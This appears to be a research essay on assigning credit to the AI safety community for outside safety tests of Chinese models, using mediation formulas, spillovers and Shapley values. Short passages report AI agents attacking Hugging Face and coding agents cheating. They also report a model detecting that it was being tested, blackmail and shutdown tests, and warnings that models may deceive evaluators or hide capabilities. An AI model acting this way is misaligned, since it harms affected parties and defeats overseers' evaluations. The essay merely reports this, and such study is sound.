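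### A benchmark that the government adopted for its own purpose

The GPQA benchmark was published in 2023 for research on supervising AI, but CAISI used it to measure GLM-5.2's knowledge of science. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

On Hart and Honoré's view, the authors deserve little or no credit for what CAISI learned, because they only gave CAISI an opportunity. CAISI made its own decision to use it, for a purpose they did not have in mind. On Lewis's view, the authors are among the causes of the report and of anything Z.ai later did because of it, whether or not they intended these effects.

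If credit requires changing the outcome, GPQA deserves almost none. It was one of nine ability benchmarks that CAISI ran on GLM-5.2. On FrontierScience, the other science benchmark, the model scored 74.5%, against 79% to 83% for the three American models. Without GPQA, CAISI would still have found GLM-5.2 somewhat behind in science, and its findings about cyberattacks and biology would have been the same.

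GPQA also reached Z.ai directly. Z.ai had already published its own GPQA score to show how capable its model was, so it adopted the benchmark without any help from a government tester. A company can use a tool this way without sharing the safety concern that led researchers to create it.

The three answers may address different questions. Hitchcock's *Three Concepts of Causation* distinguishes the concept that scientists use in causal models, the one that ordinary people use to assign responsibility and the one that metaphysicians have tried to define. An earlier entry on legal causation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes three uses of talk about causes: making predictions, explaining the past and deciding who is responsible. Hart and Honoré help most with responsibility, while Lewis's chains suit a historian who wants to know how testing developed. A funder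 deciding on its next grant needs to predict what the money will change, so the difference to the outcome matters most for estimates of impact.

### How evaluators judge advocacy

People who evaluate public programmes and political campaigns face the same problem. In 2001 John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, proposed a method called contribution analysis for programmes that have no control group. The evaluator first writes down how the programme is supposed to work, step by step, and what else could produce the same result. The evaluator then checks whether the programme went as planned, whether the steps happened in the expected order, and how strong the rival explanations are. If the account holds up, the evaluator may claim that the programme contributed to the result, but usually can't say how much.

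Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt were more sceptical in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011). They argued that no one can judge advocates by individual wins and losses, because in politics a good campaign can fail and a poor one can succeed for unrelated reasons. They advised funders to judge advocates instead by how well they adapt and how much influence they have with the people around them. A funder who followed this advice would ask whether officials and other testers rely on METR, instead of trying to prove that METR changed DeepSeek. But the funder would be asking people in the same small field, who may overrate each other.

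Mayne's method is the more useful of the two for tests of Chinese models, because it requires us to state which result we are trying to explain.

### Three ways for a norm to reach a company

A testing norm can reach a company in three ways. Outsiders may test its models, as METR and CAISI have done with DeepSeek's. Customers, reporters or regulators may come to expect tests, so that a company without published results has to explain itself. Or the company may test its own models for dangerous capabilities and report what it finds.

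Only the last of these changes the company's own practice. Outsiders' expectations may put pressure on a company, but it can ignore them. The table of tests in the first section therefore shows that the norm has reached Chinese models, but not whether it has reached the companies that make them.

### What outsiders expect

More people now expect tests than in 2023, and some of them have no connection with the safety community. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, belongs to that community and grades companies on their safety practices. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that the December 2025 edition of the institute's index gave all three Chinese companies it covered a D or D-minus, and that none had a public safety framework. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026),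 DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral all failed. These grades show only that the safety community expects more of DeepSeek, which was not in dispute.

The agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is better evidence of a wider norm. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Meta and SpaceXAI are borderline cases of developers with few ties to the AI safety community, so their signatures suggest that large American AI companies now find it hard to reject outside evaluation in public.

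It is very hard to say what made the companies sign the accord. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for outside evaluators two weeks earlier, and the president wanted an agreement. The companies also had an obvious interest in showing that they could police themselves, since the accord came with no new regulation. The safety community may have contributed to some of these pressures, but the signatures don't show that tests by METR or CAISI did. The accord is also voluntary, no Chinese developer signed it, and an auditor who assesses a company's safety practices doesn't have to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

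If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai now expect someone to test their models, that expectation may have come from the Chinese government's own testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. In July 2025, CAICT published safety results for 15 models (two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai) and rated nine of the 15 as medium risk. CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek two months later.

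China's latest national safety framework, published in September 2026, warns that models might deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. That is close to the safety community's worry about loss of control. But the framework doesn't require companies to do more as their models become more capable, so it sets only a weak expectation.

### What the companies publish

The best evidence about the companies' own practice is a count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm best known for its work on computer chips. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report published in the Indian Express, says that SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found safety results specific to the model for 31 releases (3.6%). For nine of these (1.1% of all releases), the results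 were available by the time the model came out. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the remaining 13 presumably came with statements too general to count.

The method explains part of the low figure. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the researchers read model cards, launch notes and technical papers for 741 product models and 116 research models. They counted a result only if it included a number or a substantive finding, and they did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that published eight sizes of a model and reported results only for the largest would score one out of eight. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name and divide their models differently.

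A release counted toward the 31 even if its only published result was about privacy or toxic language, so the number with published tests for dangerous capabilities could be much lower. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

Other reviews also found that safety results were missing. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026), a post in a newsletter on AI in China, gives the most detailed account of one company's recent changes. An earlier post, from May 2026, was much gloomier and reported no safety results in the latest release documents of eight leading Chinese developers. In July, CAISI looked for Z.ai's own results on cyberattacks, agent security and safeguards and found none. Z.ai was clearly able to publish test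 scores, since it had announced that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model for coding.

We can't tell from this whether outside tests had an effect. The SemiAnalysis count combines nearly six years, most of them before METR or CAISI had tested any Chinese model. To look for an effect, we would need the share of releases with results before and after outside tests began, for both the companies whose models were tested and those whose models were not. Even a rise among the tested companies would be ambiguous, because testers choose the most capable models, which companies also have the most reason to test themselves. We would also need a comparison with American companies, which the report did not provide.

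### Tests that nobody publishes

A company that publishes nothing may still be testing. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, a French version of the Reuters report, stresses that SemiAnalysis measured what companies disclose, not what they do internally. DeepSeek says publicly that it runs safety evaluations and attacks its own models to find weaknesses. It released its V3.2 model without mentioning any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called skipping such tests extremely irresponsible, but conceded that DeepSeek might have run them without publishing the results.

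The models provide some evidence of hidden safety work by their developers. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks for hijacking agents on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Its engineers could hardly have achieved this without measuring it during development. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that Fangcun AI tested in October also did better than earlier V4 models in several safety tests, including ones on blackmail and on explicit instructions to allow a shutdown. But it often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to normal use.

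Chinese companies have little reason to publish their safety tests. According to Inferential Gap, Chinese rules mainly cover illegal content, misinformation and services offered to the public, and don't require tests for dangerous capabilities. Few campaigners or worried employees would complain if a company published nothing. In surveys, 83% of people in China say AI does more good than harm, compared with 42% in the United States. Chinese developers are also short of computing power and trying to catch up with American ones, so every safety test uses resources that could go toward a better model. A company in this position might run the tests it needs but see no benefit in describing them.

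Outside tests could change a company's private practice without leaving any public trace. A DeepSeek engineer, for example, might have read METR's report and copied its tasks. The lack of published results is therefore only weak evidence that the tests had no effect. But we can't give the safety community credit for an effect just because it's possible. We would need a document or a witness.

### Z.ai's change in August 2026

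The best evidence of an effect comes from Z.ai. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 with its own scores on cyber benchmarks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Only selected security partners would get early access, for controlled tests. Inferential Gap says this was, to its author's knowledge, the first time a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release for safety reasons. CAISI had published its report on GLM-5.2 at most about a month earlier.

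Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights is better evidence of a change at the company than the scores are. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and a company will readily publish a score that beats its rivals. Holding back the weights has a downside for the developer, although two weeks is not long, and Inferential Gap criticised Z.ai for apparently setting the release date in advance instead of waiting for the test results.

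Contribution analysis asks what else could explain the change, and for Z.ai there is a lot.

| Date | Event | How it could have affected Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Z.ai's leaders sign statements at international meetings on AI safety; the company signs the safety commitments of the Seoul summit | Direct contact with safety researchers and governments |
| December 2025 | Future of Life Institute publishes its grades; Z.ai has said it is developing a plan for existential risk | Public criticism, and plans already under way |
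| January 2026 | Z.ai lists its shares in Hong Kong | More money for safety work, and more to lose from a scandal |
| 11 July 2026 | Co-founder Tang Jie promises about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) for research on how models work inside | A decision by the company's leaders |
| 17 July 2026 or later | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 | A test by the US government |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI publish their test of Kimi K3 | A test of a rival's model |
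| 14 August 2026 | Z.ai publishes cyber scores for GLM-5.3 and delays the weights | The change to explain |

Tang's letter to staff came at least six days before CAISI's report could have been public, so the report can't have caused the letter unless Z.ai knew about it in advance. The letter already argued that more powerful models need stronger safety measures, and it referred to American companies that had delayed models because of the risks. The report might still have affected how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a month later, but the company's leaders were already moving toward stronger safety measures.

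Z.ai faced other pressures at the same time. Inferential Gap mentions growing evidence of dangerous capabilities in American models and cheating by Z.ai's own coding agents. It had also predicted in May that several Chinese companies would rush to meet European rules before enforcement began in August. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a separate evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2's safety was far behind its abilities. So if an outside test did influence Z.ai, it may not have been CAISI's.

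Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and Tang attended 2024 meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists discuss catastrophic risk. Tang later co-wrote a paper on controlling systems smarter than people. Z.ai therefore appears to have closer ties to the safety community than DeepSeek or Moonshot does. If the community influenced Z.ai's decision in August, it may have done so through these direct contacts rather than through a tester. The contacts don't appear to have produced quick results, though, since an independent tracker found no evidence by February 2025 that Z.ai had carried out any of the five main parts of its Seoul commitments.

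Independent researchers also published a safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model, but according to Inferential Gap, the company did not respond and few Chinese newspapers covered it. The newsletter suggested that independent testers might be more credible in China than CAISI, and that tests of models with more foreign users might work better. The first suggestion is plausible, since Chinese readers can easily dismiss a report from a rival government whose commerce secretary boasts about American dominance. If it is right, the government tests that dominate the record may be the least likely to change how Chinese companies behave.

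One detail suggests a connection between CAISI's report and Z.ai's announcement. Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench, which CAISI had used to test GLM-5.2. But Lee and Brumley had already published results for an earlier Z.ai model when they released ExploitBench, so Z.ai could have learned about the benchmark from them. Even if Z.ai took the idea from CAISI, the benchmark came from a university group with no clear ties to the safety community, and the community's claim to credit would depend on how much it had done to make CAISI's report possible.

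## How does counting the indirect route change a counterfactual estimate?

Z.ai's case raises two separate questions: how much the safety community did to bring about an outside test, and how much an outside test changes the company. A short formula combines the answers with the effect of the community's own contact with the developer:

total effect = a + (q₁ − q₀) × d

The total effect is how much the community raised the chance that a weakly tied developer adopts its own testing for dangerous capabilities. The direct effect, *a*, is the part that comes from the community's own contact with the developer. The chance that an outside evaluator tests the developer's models is q₁ with the community and q₀ without it. An outside test raises the chance that the developer adopts its own testing by *d*.

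Without the community, the company's chance of adopting testing is *b* + q₀ × d, where *b* is the chance that it does so for its own reasons and q₀ × d is the amount added by outside tests that would have happened anyway. With the community, the chance is *b* + a + q₁ × d. The formula subtracts the first chance from the second, which removes *b*. This is useful because its value is unknown.

Medical statisticians use the same product to work out how a treatment acts. Lok and Bosch (2019), in *Causal organic indirect and direct effects*, derived it for treatments that work through an intermediate step that either happens or doesn't. They wanted to know how much new HIV drugs would help patients by reducing the persistent virus below the level a laboratory can detect. They estimated how much an undetectable level helps from data on 124 patients who had not taken such drugs, and combined that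 estimate with an assumed effect of the drugs on the virus. A researcher could similarly estimate *d* from tests by security firms that owe nothing to the safety community, and combine it with a judgement about q₁ − q₀.

The formula relies on strong assumptions. The direct and indirect effects must add, so contact with safety researchers can't make a company more or less responsive to an outside test. The community must also change only whether a test happens, not its quality or timing. Lok and Bosch assume more generally that it doesn't matter how the intermediate step came about. For example, a fall in blood pressure must protect the heart equally well whether it comes from a drug or from eating less salt. Here, a security firm's test of GLM-5.2 would have to affect Z.ai exactly as much as CAISI's did.

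A researcher who estimates *d* from real companies also has to account for how capable each company's models are. More capable models attract both kinds of testing, so simply comparing tested and untested companies would make *d* look too large.

### A worked example

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that direct contact raises the chance of adoption by 2 percentage points (a = 0.02). Suppose also that outside evaluators test the company's models with a probability of 0.9 if the community exists and 0.6 if it doesn't, and that a test raises the chance of adoption by 10 points (d = 0.10). The indirect effect is (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.10 = 0.03, and the total effect is 0.05. A funder who counted only direct contact would miss 60% of the community's effect.

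The opposite mistake is to credit the community with the whole test because the evaluator's staff and methods came from it. This is the same as setting q₀ to zero, which gives an indirect effect of 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09. That is three times the correct figure, because two-thirds of the chance of a test would have existed without the community.

The table gives the total effect for other values of q₀ and *d*, with *a* still at 0.02 and q₁ at 0.9.

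| Chance of a test without the community (q₀) | d = 0.01 | d = 0.10 | d = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (community credited with the whole test) | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.290 |
| 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.090 | 0.230 |
| 0.6 | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| 0.85 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.035 |

With *d* at 0.10, the total is 0.09 if outside tests would have been unlikely without the community and 0.025 if they would have been almost as likely. With *d* at 0.01, the total hardly changes from row to row. If companies ignore outside tests, who made those tests possible has almost no effect on the companies' own testing. There is little evidence that companies respond, so the left-hand column may be the realistic one. Who made the tests possible could still matter a good deal for other outcomes, such as what the public knows about a model.

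q₀ is the chance that anyone would have tested the company, so an estimate that considers one tester at a time can easily be too low. Suppose that without the community, the American government and a security firm would each have had an independent 0.5 chance of testing a DeepSeek model. The chance of at least one test is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Chinese testers count too, if their tests cover dangerous capabilities. According to ChinAI, CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024, ten months before METR's first DeepSeek report, and works with an industry alliance that gets companies to take part.

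### Tests that come earlier or are better

The formula gives the community no credit for a test that would have happened a year later without it. To include timing, we can measure the outcome in years of testing by the developer. Suppose we follow a company for *H* years, outside tests come *L* years earlier because of the community, and a company that adopts testing keeps it up. The expected gain through the indirect route is:

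years gained = d × [(q₁ − q₀) × H + q₀ × L]

The *H* term covers tests that would never have happened without the community, and the *L* term covers tests that would have happened anyway, but later. With the same inputs as before, a five-year period and a one-year lead, the gain is 0.10 × (1.5 + 0.6) = 0.21 years, or about 11 weeks of testing per developer. Over two years the gain is 0.12 years, half of which comes from tests happening earlier. If q₀ were also 0.9, the original formula would give an indirect effect of zero, but this formula would give 0.09 years, or almost five weeks. The readiness argument for the government tests would count through *L*.

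The community may also have made the tests better. If the real test raises the chance of adoption by d₁ and the replacement would have raised it by d₀, the indirect effect is q₁ × d₁ − q₀ × d₀. With d₁ at 0.10 and d₀ at 0.06, this is 0.09 − 0.036 = 0.054, almost twice the original 0.03. But a test from which an informed reader learns more doesn't necessarily affect the company more. Z.ai's managers might pay more attention to a crude test by a Chinese institute they deal with regularly than to a careful one by CAISI.

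Direct and indirect effects also don't always add up to the total effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, imagines a patient who takes aspirin only while taking a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect, since it would do nothing if the patient took no aspirin. If aspirin alone is useless too, there is no indirect effect either, yet the drug cures the patient.

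Direct contact and outside tests could work together in the same way. Z.ai's leaders had met safety researchers at international meetings, which may have made them more willing to act on CAISI's report than leaders without such contacts. If this contact adds another 0.05 to the effect of any outside test, the total rises by 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, from 0.05 to 0.095.

It is less clear which route should get the extra 0.045. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) describes a method by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele for dividing it further. Here, 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 comes from contact combined with tests that would have happened anyway, so it belongs with direct contact. The other 0.015 needs both the contact and the additional tests. We could assign it to either route, and *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*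 (2019) notes that such a division isn't unique. The choice doesn't change the community's total effect, but it matters to a funder choosing between grants for outreach and grants for testers.

### When the comparison group is affected too

Counting the indirect route can also change the estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that the community worked with directly. Measuring what that work achieved requires knowing what these companies would have done without it. Researchers can estimate this from developers that had little contact with the community, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only if outside testers did not carry the community's influence to them.

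Suppose 90% of engaged developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities and 40% of weakly tied ones do. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives an estimated community effect of 50 percentage points on engaged developers. Now suppose 15 of the 40 points exist only because the community made outside testers possible. Without the community, 25% of weakly tied developers would have tested their models. If engaged developers would have tested at that same rate without the community, the effect on them is 90 − 25 = 65 points.

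Researchers who run experiments call this a spillover. *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*, a guide from EGAP, a network of social scientists, gives the example of a vaccination programme in some of 50 villages. Vaccinating one village also protects its neighbours, which are then healthier than they would have been without the programme. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated villages therefore understates the programme's effect. Most experiments assume that treating one unit doesn't affect another. Ariel, Sutherland and Sherman (2018) argue in *Preventing Treatment Spillover Contamination in Criminological Field Experiments* that a highly publicised trial of police body cameras violated this assumption.

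Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, proved a general version for studies that compare how two groups change over time. The simple estimate equals the total effect on the treated group minus the average spillover onto the comparison group. In the example, that is 65 − 15 = 50. This result requires only that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment, while a comparison at a single date requires that they would have been at the same level.

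The correction should include only the part of the spillover that depended on the community. If outside testers added 15 points but two-thirds of their influence would have existed without the community, as in the earlier example, only 5 points depended on it. The baseline is then 35% and the effect on engaged developers is 55 points. The next table applies this calculation to ten developers, five engaged and five weakly tied.

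| | No spillover | 5 points depended on the community | 15 points depended on the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that would test without the community | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Effect on engaged developers | 50 points | 55 points | 65 points |
| Effect on weakly tied developers | 0 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Extra developers that test, out of ten | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The last row includes the spillover through both groups without counting it twice. In all three columns, 6.5 of the ten developers test their models, which is 90% of one group of five (4.5) plus 40% of the other (2). If only 25% would have done so without the community, 2.5 of the ten would have tested, so the difference is 4.

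A funder deciding whether to pay for METR to work with one more company should still use the original 50 points. Outside evaluators would go on testing DeepSeek's models whether or not it became a partner, so a partnership would move DeepSeek from 40% to 90%. Butts distinguishes this effect, of treating one more unit, from the effect of the whole programme. Engaged developers also face outside tests, since CAISI ran American models alongside the Chinese ones. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) covers this case: if spillovers are equally large in both groups, they cancel out, and the simple difference measures the treatment alone.

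The assumption that the two groups would otherwise have been alike is very doubtful for American and Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute warns that they are hard to compare fairly, because American companies often make voluntary commitments while Chinese ones respond more to draft laws and government standards. It found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the risks of the most advanced models. American companies might therefore have tested their models more than Chinese ones even without the safety community. If their baseline were 60%, the community's effect on them would be 30 points, whatever happened at DeepSeek. The error from assuming the two groups were alike could easily be larger than the one from spillovers, and it goes in the opposite direction.

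The institute's grades from July 2026 are of limited use for such a comparison because they partly measure engagement itself. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Three of the six indicators behind these grades concern work with outsiders, such as letting them test a model before release, so a company that works with METR will score better for that reason alone.

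### Looking for developers that the tests did not reach

The usual remedy for spillovers is a comparison group that the treatment didn't reach, and using one can change the result. Butts discusses two studies of a US programme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One study compared these neighbourhoods with places that had applied and been rejected, typically far away, and found a significant fall in poverty. The other compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of their boundaries and found no significant effect. Butts suggests that the programme may have also helped the areas just outside the boundaries, which would explain the difference.

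*Three's a crowd* (2026) measured both effects for an Italian economic zone, which raised employment by about 6.8% at the firms it was meant to help and by 3.8% in ineligible sectors. A standard method that used those sectors for comparison gave too low an estimate.

It is hard to find AI developers that are both unaffected by the tests and comparable to the tested developers. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes the same problem in studies of new factories, where leaving out too many neighbouring counties removes good comparisons and leaving out too few lets affected counties distort the estimate. SemiAnalysis covered nine Chinese developers, which are listed in The Indian Express. Four of them (ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun) appear in none of the METR or CAISI tests described above. They might serve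 as a comparison group for DeepSeek and Moonshot, but their engineers can read CAISI's public reports as easily as DeepSeek's engineers can, so distance doesn't weaken the effect of the reports in the way it weakens the effect of a factory.

The community's ideas may also reach all Chinese developers through regulation. A draft Shanghai standard, which the Future of Life Institute summarises, includes helping with biological or chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the high-risk capabilities of large models. Its drafters may have taken this list from the safety community or thought of it themselves. If they took it from the community, no Chinese developer can serve as an unaffected comparison. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) notes that researchers can't simply drop the affected units when most or all of them are affected.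 They must instead make assumptions about how the spillover works, and hardly anyone knows enough to do that well in this case.

Even without a clean comparison group, we can put an upper limit on the correction. The share of weakly tied developers that would have tested without the community can't be below zero, so a positive spillover can't exceed the share that test now. If the outcome is the share of releases with published safety results, the correction is at most the 3.6 points SemiAnalysis found. If it is the share of major developers that have published tests of a leading text model for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, the correction is zero, and so is the community's effect on these developers so far, direct or indirect.

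The limit on the correction is much higher if private testing counts. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said they regularly test their systems. If most Chinese developers test in private, outside evaluators could be responsible for much of that testing, and a correction of 15 points is possible. But that correction would depend on tests that nobody outside the companies has seen.

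### Negative effects

The indirect effect can also be negative, for example if the community's testers displace others. Sempere's *Shapley values* gives an example from charity. The Against Malaria Foundation commits $1 million to bed nets. If it had given nothing, the British aid department would have paid $500,000 towards the same nets, but the department now spends that money on something half as valuable. The charity's counterfactual impact is $1 million, minus the $500,000 it displaced, plus $250,000 for the good the department did elsewhere, which comes to $750,000.

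If CAISI's plans led a security firm to drop its own test of Kimi K3, q₀ already includes the firm's test, so we shouldn't subtract it again. As in the charity example, we should add the value of whatever the firm did instead, perhaps testing a model that nobody else had examined. The loss could still exceed the gain if the firm would have had more influence on the developer. For example, if q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.6, the actual test has an effect of 0.10, and the displaced test would have had an effect of 0.20, the indirect effect is (0.9 × 0.10) − (0.6 × 0.20) = −0.03.

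The community's involvement could also make a company take a test less seriously. If the same test would have had an effect of d₀ from an evaluator without ties to the community, and the ties reduce this to d₁, the indirect effect is negative whenever:

d₁ / d₀ < q₀ / q₁

If q₀ is 0.6, the ties would have to reduce the test's effect by more than a third for the community to do more harm than good. If q₀ is 0.85, a reduction of about 6% would be enough. Companies' trust in the evaluator therefore matters more when someone else is more likely to have run the test anyway.

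There is little evidence that companies have dismissed tests for this reason. According to the Korea Times opinion piece *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing called some recent warnings about AI "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. These were general warnings, not test results. Distrust of CAISI as an arm of the American government also doesn't count against the community's involvement, because a replacement from the same government would have faced the same distrust.

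Outside tests might also make companies less likely to do their own. A developer that is short of computing power could skip its own tests because CAISI will test its model for free, which would make *d* negative. The comparison group would then make the community's effect look too large instead of too small. If 45% of weakly tied developers would have tested their models without the community, rather than the 40% that do now, the effect on engaged developers falls from 50 points to 45. Across the ten developers in the table, the community would account for two extra developers that test, rather than the 2.5 in the simple estimate.

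## How can credit be divided when several parties were needed?

So far the calculations have measured only the safety community's effect and taken everyone else's contribution as given. But the American government, METR's donors, the staff who run the tests and the researchers who write the benchmarks could each calculate their own effect on the same tests. Their answers could all be correct and still add up to more tests than took place.

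### Why the estimates don't add up

In the previous section's hypothetical example, a developer's models had a 0.9 chance of an outside test with the community and a 0.6 chance without it. Suppose the 0.6 comes entirely from a government testing programme, and that if the government did nothing, the community would have only a 0.2 chance of getting a test done.

community's but-for credit = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

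government's but-for credit = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7

The two credits add up to 1.0, but the programme achieves only 0.9. Together, the parties achieve 0.1 more than the sum of what they would achieve separately (0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8), perhaps because the government has money and authority while the community has people who know how to run the tests. That extra 0.1 disappears if either party leaves, so each party's credit includes all of it.

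When the parties duplicate each other, their credits add up to too little. Sempere gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If either man hadn't invented it, the other still would have, so each gets zero but-for credit for one of the most useful ideas in mathematics. Similarly, if CAISI and a security firm had both been certain to run the same cyber test on GLM-5.2, neither would get any credit for the result. Scaling the credits can't fix this, because both would still be zero.

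### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. Imagine that the parties join one at a time, and write down how much each adds when it arrives. Then do this for every possible order and take each party's average. If v(S) is what a group S would achieve by itself, the Shapley value of party *i* among *n* parties is:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

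Two parties can join in only two orders. If the community joins first, it adds 0.2 and the government then adds 0.7. If the government joins first, it adds 0.6 and the community then adds 0.3.

community: ½ × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25

government: ½ × (0.6 + 0.7) = 0.65

These credits add up to the whole result, here 0.9, because the amounts the parties add do so in every order. The rule has three other properties. Parties that would add the same amounts get the same credit, a party that never adds anything gets none, and the credits from two separate programmes can be added. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four. The property about parties that add nothing doesn't follow from the others, contrary to Sempere's suggestion. An equal split among everyone on the list has the other three properties, but it would give credit to a listed organisation that had done nothing.

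### When one contributor becomes two

The community's part in a test usually involves at least a funder and a group of staff. Suppose neither achieves anything without the other, so the community's 0.2 and its extra contribution alongside the government depend on both. If either the funder or the staff leave, the chance of a test falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Each can therefore truthfully claim a but-for credit of 0.3, and with the government's 0.7 the claims now add up to 1.3.

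Three parties can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Funder adds | Staff add | Government adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder, staff, government | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Funder, government, staff | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Staff, funder, government | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Staff, government, funder | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Government, funder, staff | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Government, staff, funder | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.633 |

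The total is again 0.9, but the community's combined credit has risen from 0.25 to 0.267 because the community is now counted as two parties, although nobody did any more work.

This is because the Shapley value divides the extra 0.1 equally among the parties needed to produce it. The community gets half of it if counted as one party and two-thirds if counted as two. If we split the community into more and more indispensable parties, its total credit would approach 0.3 but never reach it. If we instead split the government into three agencies that all had to agree, the community would get only a quarter of the extra 0.1, and its credit would fall to 0.225. The choice of parties can therefore move the community's credit anywhere between 0.2 and 0.3 in this example, which is tolerable.

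The range is much wider for a contributor who could have done nothing alone. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of its ten million people, and a charity that raises this to 35% by sending reminders for $100,000. If the government counts as one party, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000, at $2.20 each. A benchmark author is in a similar position, because the questions have no effect until someone runs them on a model.

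One remedy is to agree on the main parties first, divide the credit among them, and then divide each party's credit internally. The community would keep its 0.25 however many organisations it contained, and the funder and staff would get 0.125 each. Game theorists call this the Owen value. It removes the reward for splitting up, but people may well disagree about whether METR and a foundation that has never funded it belong to the same party.

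### The case for Shapley values

Sempere argued in 2019 that how credit is divided affects decisions as well as fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. One project costs $2,000 and is worth 15 units of good, and two others cost $1,000 and are worth 10 units each. If they both give to the expensive project, each can claim a but-for credit of 15, because the project would fail if either withdrew. If they fund the two cheaper ones, each can claim only 10. Donors seeking the most but-for credit could therefore choose the expensive project and produce 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley values, each would get 7.5 for the expensive project and 10 for a cheaper one, so they would choose the cheaper projects.

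*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (David Manheim, 2023) argued that the way effective altruists use but-for reasoning makes them worse at cooperating. Manheim gives the example of a donor who overclaims by paying $5,000 for bed nets and saying the money saved a life, though health officials collected the malaria data, someone else paid for distribution, local groups handed out the nets, and families had to use them. He also worried that a funder who reasons this way will try to get others to pay for shared goals so that its own money goes further, when it would do better to plan with them.

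In his vaccine example, three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success, so each has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. That 12.5% is each team's but-for credit. The three credits add up to 37.5%, although the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5%. Under the Shapley value, the first team to join adds 50 percentage points, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Averaged over all joining orders, each team gets about 29 points, and the three shares add up to the full 87.5.

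For tests of Chinese models, the argument about overclaiming is easier to accept than the argument about decisions. METR, its donors and the American government all have reasons to claim the same work as their own achievement, and anyone comparing their reports needs a way to avoid counting it several times. It is much less clear that any of them should use a share of the credit to decide what to do next.

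### Two objections from the replies

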